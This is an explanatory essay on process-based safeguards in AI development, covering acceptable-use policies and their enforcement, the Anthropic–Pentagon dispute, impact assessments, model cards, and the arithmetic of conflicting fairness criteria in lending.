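# Process-based safeguards in AI development: use policies, written justifications and risk assessments

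## What process-based safeguards are and what they are meant to do

A process-based safeguard is a rule that requires people to follow a set process when they make a decision and to keep a record of it, but leaves the decision itself to them. Companies that develop artificial intelligence, and companies that build products on it, handle many of their ethical decisions this way. For example, a lender that wants to build a credit model on a commercial language model such as Anthropic's Claude will meet three such safeguards, each with its own document, before it uses the model to make lending decisions.

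An acceptable-use policy is the part of a developer's contract or licence that sets out what customers may not do with its model, and on what conditions they may do risky things. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats approving or refusing a loan as high-risk, along with producing a credit score for that purpose. A qualified person with the power to change the model's recommendation has to review it before the lender acts on it, and the lender has to tell the applicant that it used AI. These conditions don't determine who should get a loan. Anthropic waives the human review for a few decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for loans, so the reviewer has to look at approvals too.

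The lender writes the next document, a written justification, itself. It records which fairness criterion the lender chose, what else it considered and why. A fairness criterion is a mathematical condition that the model's decisions or errors must meet across groups of people. Under one candidate, the four-fifths rule from American discrimination law, a selection rate for a disadvantaged group looks suspect if it falls below 80% of the rate for the advantaged group. A lender that approved 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants would fail, because the ratio is 75%. The lender might prefer to compare how often the model turned down applicants in each group who would have repaid. Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022), in *Obligations to assess*, use credit as an example and argue that developers should have to justify how their systems meet public expectations of fairness. They also point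 out that the four-fifths rule, though popular in fairness software, has no clear empirical grounding.

The lender then writes an impact assessment before deployment, a structured account of whom the application may harm, how badly, and what the lender will do about it. European data protection law already requires a version of this, and a company that finds a high risk must consult its national authority, as Reisman, Schultz and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018). After the assessment, the lender could still launch the model as it stands, change it or drop it.

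### Rules about process, outcomes and technology

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. An outcome rule applies to results. It might require that a lender's rate of wrongful refusals differ between groups by at most two percentage points, and let the lender choose how to meet that limit. A technology rule applies to the way the lender does the work. It might require the lender to run every output through a specified filter, or to delete race from its data. A process rule applies at the planning stage and requires the lender to look for hazards, decide what to do about them, monitor the results and write all of this down.

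Coglianese and Lazer were writing about rules that governments back with penalties. Many AI safeguards are backed by a contract or a developer's own promise, which is weaker. Applying Coglianese and Lazer's conclusions to AI without allowing for this difference would be a mistake.

American court rulings show how little a pure process rule requires. The National Environmental Policy Act requires U.S. federal agencies to study the environmental damage a project may do. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law exists to prevent "uninformed—rather than unwise" decisions. Once an agency had taken a hard look at the damage, this law did not stop it from going ahead with the project. The court took the same view in 2025, when Justice Brett Kavanaugh described the law as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as E&E News reported in *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on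 NEPA reviews*.

The term "process-based" describes individual rules, and one document may contain several types of rule. Anthropic's conditions for credit decisions are procedural, but the same policy bans customers from using its models to make or suggest decisions about arrest or sentencing, even with review or disclosure.

### Why procedure appeals

Coglianese and Lazer argue that an outcome rule is a good choice when a regulator can measure results cheaply, because firms can then find their own cheapest way to comply. A technology rule can work when firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, since one good solution then suits nearly all of them. The case for process rules is strongest when neither condition holds. The regulator then cannot measure the harm or prescribe a solution, but the firm knows a good deal about both, and a duty to plan can put that knowledge to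 use. They stress that this benefit is only potential. A firm that does not care about the public goal may write the plan and then take no expensive steps to carry it out.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI fits this description because people use the same language model for drafting, coding and research, and both the models and their uses keep changing. They give an example of how a technology rule can go wrong. If the law bans racial variables, a model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes, which correlate with race, and the ban may even stop the developer from finding this out. They make exceptions for narrow tasks, such as AI-assisted braking in a car, which can be checked with the ordinary braking test.

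A credit model is probably more like the brakes than like a general-purpose chatbot, because it does one thing and anyone with access to the lender's files can count approvals by group. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, this favours an outcome rule, at least for approvals. Wrongful refusals are harder to count because a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A cap on the gap in wrongful refusals between groups would therefore rest partly on estimates.

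Besides the difficulty of measurement, people disagree about whether a fair lender equalises approval rates or error rates, and a legislature that wrote either into law would be taking a side. Oduro and colleagues think assessments are most useful in such cases, where interests compete and nobody can foresee all the results, because they give the parties a common basis for arguing about which outcome they want. This is a real advantage, but someone still has to choose between the competing values. An outcome rule has the legislature make that choice in public, while a process rule leaves it to the lender's staff and can at most require them to acknowledge that they made it.

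Selbst (2021) argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that assessments are most useful when a project's effects on society are unknown and hard to measure, the people able to estimate them have too little reason to do so, and the public has no other way to get the information. He thinks algorithmic harms meet all these conditions. He also warns that a regulator who depends on what the firm knows has to leave the firm a great deal of discretion over its own assessment.

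### Four things a document can do

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is built around the idea that writing a document can make its author think. A datasheet answers questions about a dataset: why and how its creators collected it, what it contains, and what others should and should not use it for. The creators should read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans, and the questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. A lender answering them might notice that its repayment records cover only people whom earlier loan officers approved. Gebru and colleagues insist that nobody should automate the exercise, because automation would remove the reflection. On that view, a lender that had a language model draft its datasheet might still inform readers, but its own staff would have skipped the reflection that was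 supposed to improve the data.

Developers can also write documents to inform other people. The standard example in AI is the model card, a short document in a set format that states a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a length of one or two pages. The card starts with basic facts such as the developer and the version, then lists the developer's intended uses and those it considers out of scope. It then describes the data and test results, with reasons for the choice of metrics, and ends with ethical considerations and caveats.

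Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break the results down by group and by combinations of groups. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which hired white women for secretarial jobs and Black men for factory jobs. Because the company hired both women and Black people, the judges concluded that it could not be discriminating against Black women. A lender that reported refusals for women and for Black applicants separately could also miss discrimination against Black women.

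Model cards are meant for readers ranging from engineers comparing models to people affected by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. All of these readers depend on the writer's candour. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and the same must be true of a model card.

An organisation can use a document to bind itself or its customers. If the lender ignores the conditions on credit decisions, Anthropic may warn it, limit its access or cut it off. Developers also make promises about their own conduct, above all in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their most capable models. But many documents bind nobody. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law under which firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace them through the plant, draw up a plan for using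 less and have a state-authorised planner certify it. The firms need not carry out the plan, and the public never sees it, so the law relied almost entirely on planning to make firms think about their use of chemicals. American food safety rules require more. A meat processor chooses its own limits at each critical point in production but must keep to them, and government inspectors may examine its records.

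Lastly, a document can provide a record for assigning blame or repairing harm later. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that such a record produces accountability only if it goes to a body with the power to demand changes or provide a remedy. In environmental assessment, that body is an agency separate from the company that wants to build. In human rights assessments, the company typically commissions the study and decides for itself which findings to act on, with bad publicity as the main outside check.

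Metcalf and colleagues also worry that assessors measure what they can standardise, which may be very different from the harm itself. For example, they will estimate the pollutants in a river when people are suffering from illness and spoiled crops. The lender could faithfully report its ratio of approval rates every year and never learn what happened to the people it refused.

These purposes can conflict. A team thinks best when it writes down its worst fears about a product, but if the record can later be used to assign blame, the company's lawyers have a reason to remove those fears from it. Selbst expects the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability to frustrate early reflection in the short term. He is more hopeful about documentation, which can inform policymakers even when firms comply only in part.

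### Origins

Most of these safeguards are modeled on the environmental impact statement, which the National Environmental Policy Act has required of American federal agencies since 1970. Selbst notes that private firms have been involved from early on because the act also covers projects that need federal money or permits. Governments and companies adapted the idea for privacy, human rights and data protection, and Canada now requires an assessment for automated decisions in government, though Selbst reports some doubt about how often departments complete it. Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, drew on these precedents in 2018 to propose assessments for public agencies, with public comment and access for outside researchers. Datasheets appeared the same year, and Mitchell and colleagues presented model cards at a conference in January 2019. Developers of language models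 then turned to use policies. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) that took effect that June already had special requirements for high-risk uses. Frontier safety frameworks date from September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Process rules are now part of AI law too. Coglianese and Crum count the European Union's AI Act among them because it requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems, alongside some outright bans.

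### Whether the paperwork improves outcomes

The central question about these documents is whether they change substantive outcomes, meaning who suffers harm, who gets unfair treatment, and what a developer releases or withholds. Would our lender have treated its applicants worse without its three documents? The main alternative is symbolic compliance, in which a firm adopts the forms a rule requires without changing its practice.

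Theoretical work can identify the conditions under which having to give reasons ought to change a decision, but not how often companies meet them. Experiments can isolate the effect of justification by randomly assigning people to justify their choices or not, though the decisions are usually much smaller than a product launch. Surveys of published documents can show what those documents leave out. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 26 sets of ethical guidelines, among other sources, and found that developers emphasize capability and reliability and tend to overlook fairness. Such a survey cannot establish whether the models with sparse cards caused harm.

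New York City made bias audits of hiring software compulsory, so its experience can show how employers respond to such a requirement. An audit, in which someone who did not do the work examines it against stated criteria, can test whether a company's records match its practice, but the practice may be poor even when they match. Case reports can show that an assessment changed a decision at least once, and how, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens because companies choose which cases to report. The evidence goes back furthest in fields such as medicine and pollution control, where researchers can count deaths or emissions before and after a procedure was introduced. Applying that evidence to AI requires arguing that an AI developer is similar enough to a hospital or a chemical plant for the comparison to hold.

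## Acceptable-use policies and their enforcement

Of the lender's three documents, only the acceptable-use policy comes from another company, Anthropic, which can cut off the lender's access if the lender breaks it. Whether Anthropic would notice a breach depends a good deal on how the lender accesses the model.

### How a policy binds a user

A lender that buys access directly from Anthropic accepts the policy as part of its contract. The policy also covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud company or reseller, and people who use products built on Claude. The model usually runs on a server that Anthropic or a partner controls, so one of them can monitor the traffic and close the account.

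Researchers describe the legal weight of these policies differently. Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Private ordering, generative AI and the 'platformisation paradigm'*, compared the terms of 13 generative AI services as they stood in early 2023. They class acceptable-use policies as softer instruments that are good for public relations but harder to enforce than terms and conditions. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, calls the policies legally binding, but he counts only rules that a developer's terms or licence contain or refer to. Both can be right, since a policy published on a web page is not binding until a contract incorporates it.

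The terms also shift liability to users. In every service that Edwards and colleagues checked, the user bore the risk if the model's output infringed someone's copyright. Klyman thinks use policies similarly shift responsibility for harmful uses in general from the developer to the user. He objects that some users can't bear that responsibility, such as someone at risk of self-harm who turns to a chatbot for help. The objection is weaker when the user is a lender, which has lawyers and chose to automate its decisions.

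Cloud companies complicate enforcement because they have their own use policies and sell models from many developers. Klyman compared policies by checking whether they agreed on each of 127 kinds of prohibited use. Amazon's cloud business sold models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the items. Amazon would have had to enforce several quite different policies, and Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies did this. OpenAI has since tightened its control over such companies. Its *Usage policies* (2026) require platforms to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to OpenAI's models.

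Enforcement is weakest when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The lender can then download the model and run it on its own computers. It still accepts a licence with use restrictions, but the developer cannot see how the lender uses the model and has no account to close. The main remedy left is a lawsuit, and Klyman describes several obstacles. These licences rest on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. One legal analysis he cites argues that a developer could not sue people who got the model from a licensee, and that the licensee has no duty to enforce the rules against them.

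Klyman still expects most companies to comply with use policies, because their lawyers dislike risk. That seems right for a bank, but the reasoning doesn't apply to a fraudster, who has no compliance department. He also found that open-weight developers banned slightly more uses on average than closed ones (24.5 against 20). One of his explanations is that developers lose little by adding bans they can't enforce.

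### A loan application under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's current acceptable-use policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. It has three parts: standards that apply to everyone, requirements for high-risk uses, and additional guidelines for products such as chatbots and agents.

To have Claude read each application and recommend approval or refusal, the lender must first meet the universal standards. Most of these ban things unrelated to lending, such as designing weapons or attacking a power grid, but a few apply to ordinary lending. Anthropic bans predatory lending and discrimination on grounds such as race or disability. It also bans scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent, so the lender could not secretly use Claude to judge applicants' character from their social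 media posts.

Next, the lender must decide whether Claude is making a high-risk recommendation. Credit is one of eleven areas on Anthropic's list, and it covers a loan's amount, rate and limit as well as its approval. Claude may summarise an applicant's bank statements for a loan officer without triggering the requirements, because that is internal analysis. It may also apply a fixed formula, such as a ceiling on debt relative to income, as long as it exercises no judgement about the applicant. The requirements apply once Claude recommends refusing a particular person.

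A lender that uses Claude for credit recommendations must have a person "meaningfully review" each case and must tell the applicant that it uses AI, though it need not name Claude. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate a credit recommendation, and a licence if the law requires one, and remains responsible for the result. If the applicant deals with a chatbot, the additional guidelines require the lender to disclose that too, at the start of each session or in the interface.

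Whether a lender complies depends largely on what "meaningfully" means. Anthropic sets no minimum time per file, does not ask how often reviewers disagree with Claude, and does not require the lender to keep a record of the reviews. A loan officer who clicked through 300 recommendations a day could claim to have reviewed them all. Anthropic could not easily disprove this, because the review takes place in the lender's office after Claude has produced its answer.

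The requirements for physical equipment are easier to check. If Claude controls a machine that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Limits on things like speed, force and temperature must be built into the machine or into a controller that works independently of the model. An inspector can test the connection requirement by unplugging the network cable and seeing whether a robot arm stops, but there is no comparable test for whether a loan officer was paying attention.

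Anthropic's current requirements for high-risk uses are broader than the ones they replaced. *Usage policy update* (2025) said that the requirements applied when a model's output was consumer-facing, and not to dealings between businesses, so a lender that used Claude only in its back office might have argued that it was exempt. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation.

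### How developers' rules differ

OpenAI's policy, in force since 20 November 2026, covers credit much more briefly. It bans automating high-stakes actions without human review, and lists credit among the sensitive areas. The ban in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) covered only high-stakes "decisions". The new wording adds transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's interests. This change suits models that act as agents, because an agent could submit a damaging form without anyone making what they would call a decision.

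OpenAI's policy does not define who is qualified to review, and it contains no general requirement to tell applicants that AI was involved. But it is stricter than Anthropic's on profiling, because it bans evaluating people by their social behaviour or personal traits, even if they consent. A lender's product could therefore comply with one company's policy and violate the other's.

Meta's licence for Llama 2, an open-weight language model from 2023, prohibits discrimination in the provision of credit but does not require a person to review each decision. Its terms on machinery are stricter than Anthropic's. Klyman points out that Meta bans any use of Llama 2 to operate heavy machinery that presents a risk of injury, without defining heavy machinery. A robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands might be in breach, while Anthropic would allow the same work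 with a stop button and independent limits. Meta's licence also makes users cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over their use of the model. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, carried the Llama 2 licence when Klyman wrote, so Meta's terms applied to many products that Meta had no part in making.

Klyman's study is the best snapshot of how much the rules varied in April 2024. He collected the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main model. He counted a use as prohibited only if the policy named it in nearly the same words as his category, which gave him the list of 127 prohibited uses. Anthropic named 69 of them, OpenAI 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi six. Misinformation and harassment were the most common, each named in 26 policies, while only seven policies named weapons. The counts are a poor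 measure of strictness because all 30 policies also had a catch-all ban on illegal content, and a short policy can still be strict.

Klyman found far less information about enforcement. Of 14 developers that took part in a transparency survey, ten gave general information about how they enforced their policies. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal enforcement decisions, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason for them. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy. With so little information, Klyman could not tell whether the policies limited dangerous uses, and he suspected that some companies published them mainly to look responsible.

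Anthropic now publishes enforcement figures every six months. It has also dropped its blanket ban on lobbying and campaign content, after users said the ban hindered policy research and civic education. It now bans only political uses that are deceptive, disruptive or involve targeting voters. OpenAI still bans political campaigning and lobbying, so the fragmentation Klyman described remains.

Klyman also worried that strict enforcement would block useful work, especially by safety researchers who need to provoke bad behaviour to study it. Anthropic now lets cybersecurity and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI's policy still prohibits "unsolicited safety testing".

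### Detection, bans and appeals

OpenAI used to vet applications before they launched. According to its policy's change log, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022. In November, the month it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. Advance approval has since returned only for a few cases, such as national security work and platforms that resell access, so for nearly everyone else enforcement starts only after they have begun using the service.

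Enforcement begins with software. To find child abuse images, for example, Anthropic compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images and uses a classifier, a model trained to recognise a type of content, to catch new ones. Anthropic also learns of possible violations through reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Some safeguards block an answer as the model produces it, though Anthropic says that triggering a block is not in itself a violation.

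Anthropic's penalties range from a warning to a ban, and the company does not promise to apply them in order. A banned user can submit an appeal form, and, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, its safeguards team can then look into why the account was disabled. A user can most clearly expect a person to be involved at this stage. It is harder to establish how much human review comes before a ban.

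Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), last updated in July. That is about 63,000 a day, so software almost certainly makes most of the decisions. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans.

These figures differ sharply from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reported 690,000 for the following six months. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. Bans then rose almost eightfold in half a year. The share of appeals that succeeded also rose, from 3.3% to 10.6%, if one uses the earlier appeal numbers from No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts.

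The figures are good evidence that tens of thousands of Anthropic's bans were wrong, but they do not give an upper limit. The 10.6% cannot be applied to all the bans, which would give 1.2 million wrongly banned accounts, because people who appeal are not a random sample. A wrongly banned customer has more reason to appeal than someone running thousands of spam accounts, so the share of wrong bans is probably higher among appeals than among all bans. But some wrongly banned customers leave without appealing, and Anthropic decides the appeals itself, so the number of successful appeals may understate the number of wrong bans.

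Ban totals are a poor guide to misuse. Anthropic's total includes accounts banned for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported countries, and the company doesn't break the total down by reason. A student who signs up from an unsupported country and a criminal writing ransomware each count as one ban. The total could also rise because Anthropic has more users, its detection improved, or spammers opened more accounts.

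Most importantly, a count of bans leaves out violators the company did not catch. For example, Anthropic made 15,079 reports of child abuse material to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. About five in six came from matching images that investigators already knew, and 2,018 came from its classifier for new material. These figures don't show how much new material the classifier missed. Google's report of no enforcement actions is ambiguous for the same reason, since it could mean that nobody misused the model or that nobody checked. To estimate what a company misses, someone would have to review a random sample of traffic by hand, or plant violations and count how many the system caught.

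The gap is even wider for our lender. Monitoring can detect a request for malware because the violation is in the text, but a skipped review or a missing disclosure doesn't appear there. Even a perfect classifier would therefore not enforce the conditions on credit.

### When the customer is a government

A company may learn of a breach from outside, as Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and in September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli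 defence ministry. He said the review had relied on Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's content. He also credited the Guardian with having sources whose information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

Microsoft's policy affected a powerful customer, but only after journalists detected the violation. The company kept its other contracts with the ministry, and a customer that loses one cloud provider can move its data to another.

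Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a clause in the company's published policy. The clause lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges that the contract and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms. OpenAI similarly grants exceptions case by case, each limited to an approved partner and use, and requires national security customers to preserve human judgement over the use of force. Klyman noted that custom contracts of this kind are not public. A reader can therefore learn the rules for a lender from either company's policy, but not necessarily those for an intelligence agency.

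The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives some details of Anthropic's terms for military use. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the written terms. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it.

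In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or he might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal supply chain risk designations followed in early March.

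Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than comparable AI models. Lin also noted that, the day after the designation, a Pentagon official had emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here".

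The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the other statute or the Constitution (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). He considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic had itself cited Claude's unreliability as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons.

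On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, since it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and the Pentagon may continue to exclude Claude until the court acts.

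### Who should set the limits

Anthropic based its refusal largely on knowledge of its own product. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its models fail, and that military decisions belonged to the government. He also argued that "lawful" was too weak a standard for surveillance because existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one. Anthropic's appeal to its product knowledge is close to the usual argument for process rules, that the firm knows more about the hazard than the regulator does. But it supports the limit on autonomous weapons, which concerns reliability, better than the limit on surveillance. How far a government should watch its own citizens is mainly a political question, in which an AI developer has no special expertise.

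Critics object that nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A Pentagon official testified that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic proposed that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If so, the complaint about a veto had some basis, at least for the uses those limits covered, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in operations. Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of the objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because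 commanders then cannot be sure what they may do with the technology.

Thayer and Lin both accept that Anthropic may refuse to sell, and Lin held that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes. They disagree about whether the government may also label a company a security risk after a failed negotiation. According to the evidence in Lin's ruling, the Pentagon could easily have used another supplier. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. The worry about a private veto would be much stronger if only one company could supply a capable model, or if the supplier could switch it off remotely.

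Klyman makes the same complaint about legitimacy on behalf of ordinary users. Developers write their policies without input from users, largely to reduce their own legal and reputational risks. The complaint seems stronger here than in the Pentagon's case, because the Pentagon and corporate customers can negotiate the terms, while an individual can only accept or refuse them.

Anthropic's refusal shows that a use policy can be more than symbolic compliance. The company had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and it told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It is much less clear that the refusal prevented any surveillance or autonomous attack. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* reports that the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI. The terms those companies agreed to now partly determine what the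 military may do with AI. OpenAI's published principles also rule out mass domestic surveillance, but outsiders have no way to check how its military customers use its models.

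## Written justifications of a fairness criterion

Anthropic's policy bans discrimination in lending but does not define a fair set of lending decisions, so our lender has to choose a fairness criterion itself. That choice needs justification because the common criteria conflict, and the one the lender picks affects which applicants it wrongly turns away.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose the lender has a model that predicts which applicants will default, and it refuses everyone the model flags. The common criteria compare groups on one or more of these measures:

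- The selection rate is the share of all applicants in a group that the model flags. Here a flag means a refusal, so the approval rate is the remainder.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of applicants who would have repaid that the model flags anyway. These are the wrongful refusals.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of future defaulters that the model misses.
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged applicants who would in fact have defaulted.

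A group's base rate, p, is the share of its applicants who would default. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the base rate, precision and the two error rates always obey one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation can be derived by counting people. In a group of n people, pn would default, and the model flags pn(1 − FNR) of them. For each defaulter it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who would have repaid. At a PPV of 0.8, it wrongly flags one person for every four defaulters it flags. The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by (1 − p)n, the number who would have repaid.

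Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants each, and half of group A and a fifth of group B would default. The model has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have defaulted | 400 | 160 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 100 | 40 |
| Approved, defaults | 100 | 40 |
| Approved, repays | 400 | 760 |
| Selection rate (refusals) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
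| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False negative rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

For group A the equation gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The lender therefore refuses creditworthy applicants in group A four times as often, solely because the base rates differ, even though the model is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of defaulters.

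The same arithmetic lay behind a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, software that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news site ProPublica correctly reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal precision and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

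The conflict between precision and error rates disappears if the base rates are equal, because the same numbers then go into the equation for both groups. It also disappears if the model predicts perfectly, since precision is then 1 and nobody is wrongly refused. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores. They required a score to be calibrated, so that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 30% default. They also required the average score among defaulters to be the same in both groups, and the average score among people who repay to be the same in both groups. A score can meet all these conditions only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Even a score that nearly meets them needs nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

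Better prediction would not equalise approval rates. A perfect model would refuse 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ, a score with any predictive value that gives both groups equal selection rates at every cut-off cannot also give them equal error rates, or mean the same thing in both groups.

They also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. If the groups' data differ in any way, some further comparison between them will be unequal, even when the base rates match. Many differences in data are not unfair to anyone, so an unequal comparison does not by itself show that a model is unfair. But because no checklist is complete, a lender whose model meets ten criteria still has to explain why it chose those ten.

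### Who gains under each criterion

The lender's model already meets the criterion of equal precision. A refusal is equally strong evidence of a future default in both groups, which suits the lender. Creditworthy applicants in group A fare worse under this criterion, because the lender refuses 100 of them and only 40 in group B.

Equal false positive rates would help those applicants. To bring the rate in group A down to 5% with the same model, the lender would have to flag fewer people there and miss more defaulters. Suppose it refused 25 creditworthy applicants in group A and caught 250 defaulters. Loans would then go to another 75 creditworthy people and another 150 who would default. The lender would bear most of the loss, though a default also hurts the borrower. Precision in group A would rise to 91%, so the lender would no longer meet its old criterion.

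The lender could also equalise the rates by treating group B worse. If it refused 160 creditworthy applicants in that group instead of 40, the false positive rate would be 20% in both groups and nobody in group A would be better off. How the lender intends to meet the criterion is therefore important, and a justification that names only the criterion leaves it out.

Equal selection rates would shift loans towards group A. The lender now approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B, which fails the four-fifths rule. If it split the same 700 refusals evenly, it would refuse 350 people in each group. Even if it could predict every default, it would then approve 150 people in group A who would default and refuse 150 in group B who would repay. A lender might still accept these errors if it believed that past discrimination had caused the difference in default rates.

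### Procedures for choosing and recording a criterion

*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021), by two researchers at the insurer AXA, presents the Fairness Compass, a decision tree meant to make the choice systematic. Its branches end in different criteria. Our lender would first decide whether a policy, such as a quota, obliges it to give the groups equal representation. If not, it must decide whether its criterion should reflect the difference in default rates. A lender that attributes the difference to faulty data, or to past discrimination it wants to help correct, treats the base rates as equal and ends up with equal approval rates.

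If the lender accepts the difference as real, it next considers whether it has reliable records of the true outcome, which it has only for applicants it approved. Ruf and Detyniecki advise against criteria based on error rates when reliable records are lacking. Their advice again favours equal approval rates.

A lender that trusts its records then chooses between precision and recall, the share of actual positives that a model finds. Ruf and Detyniecki's rule of thumb is to equalise precision when a positive prediction leads to something punitive, such as a fraud investigation, and recall when it leads to a benefit. For loans, they treat repayment as the positive outcome and suggest recall, so that the lender approves the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. But our lender's model predicts default, so a positive prediction leads to a refusal, and the same rule of thumb would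 favour precision. Relabelling the outcome would be enough to change the lender's criterion for the same loans, and the two criteria conflict in our example.

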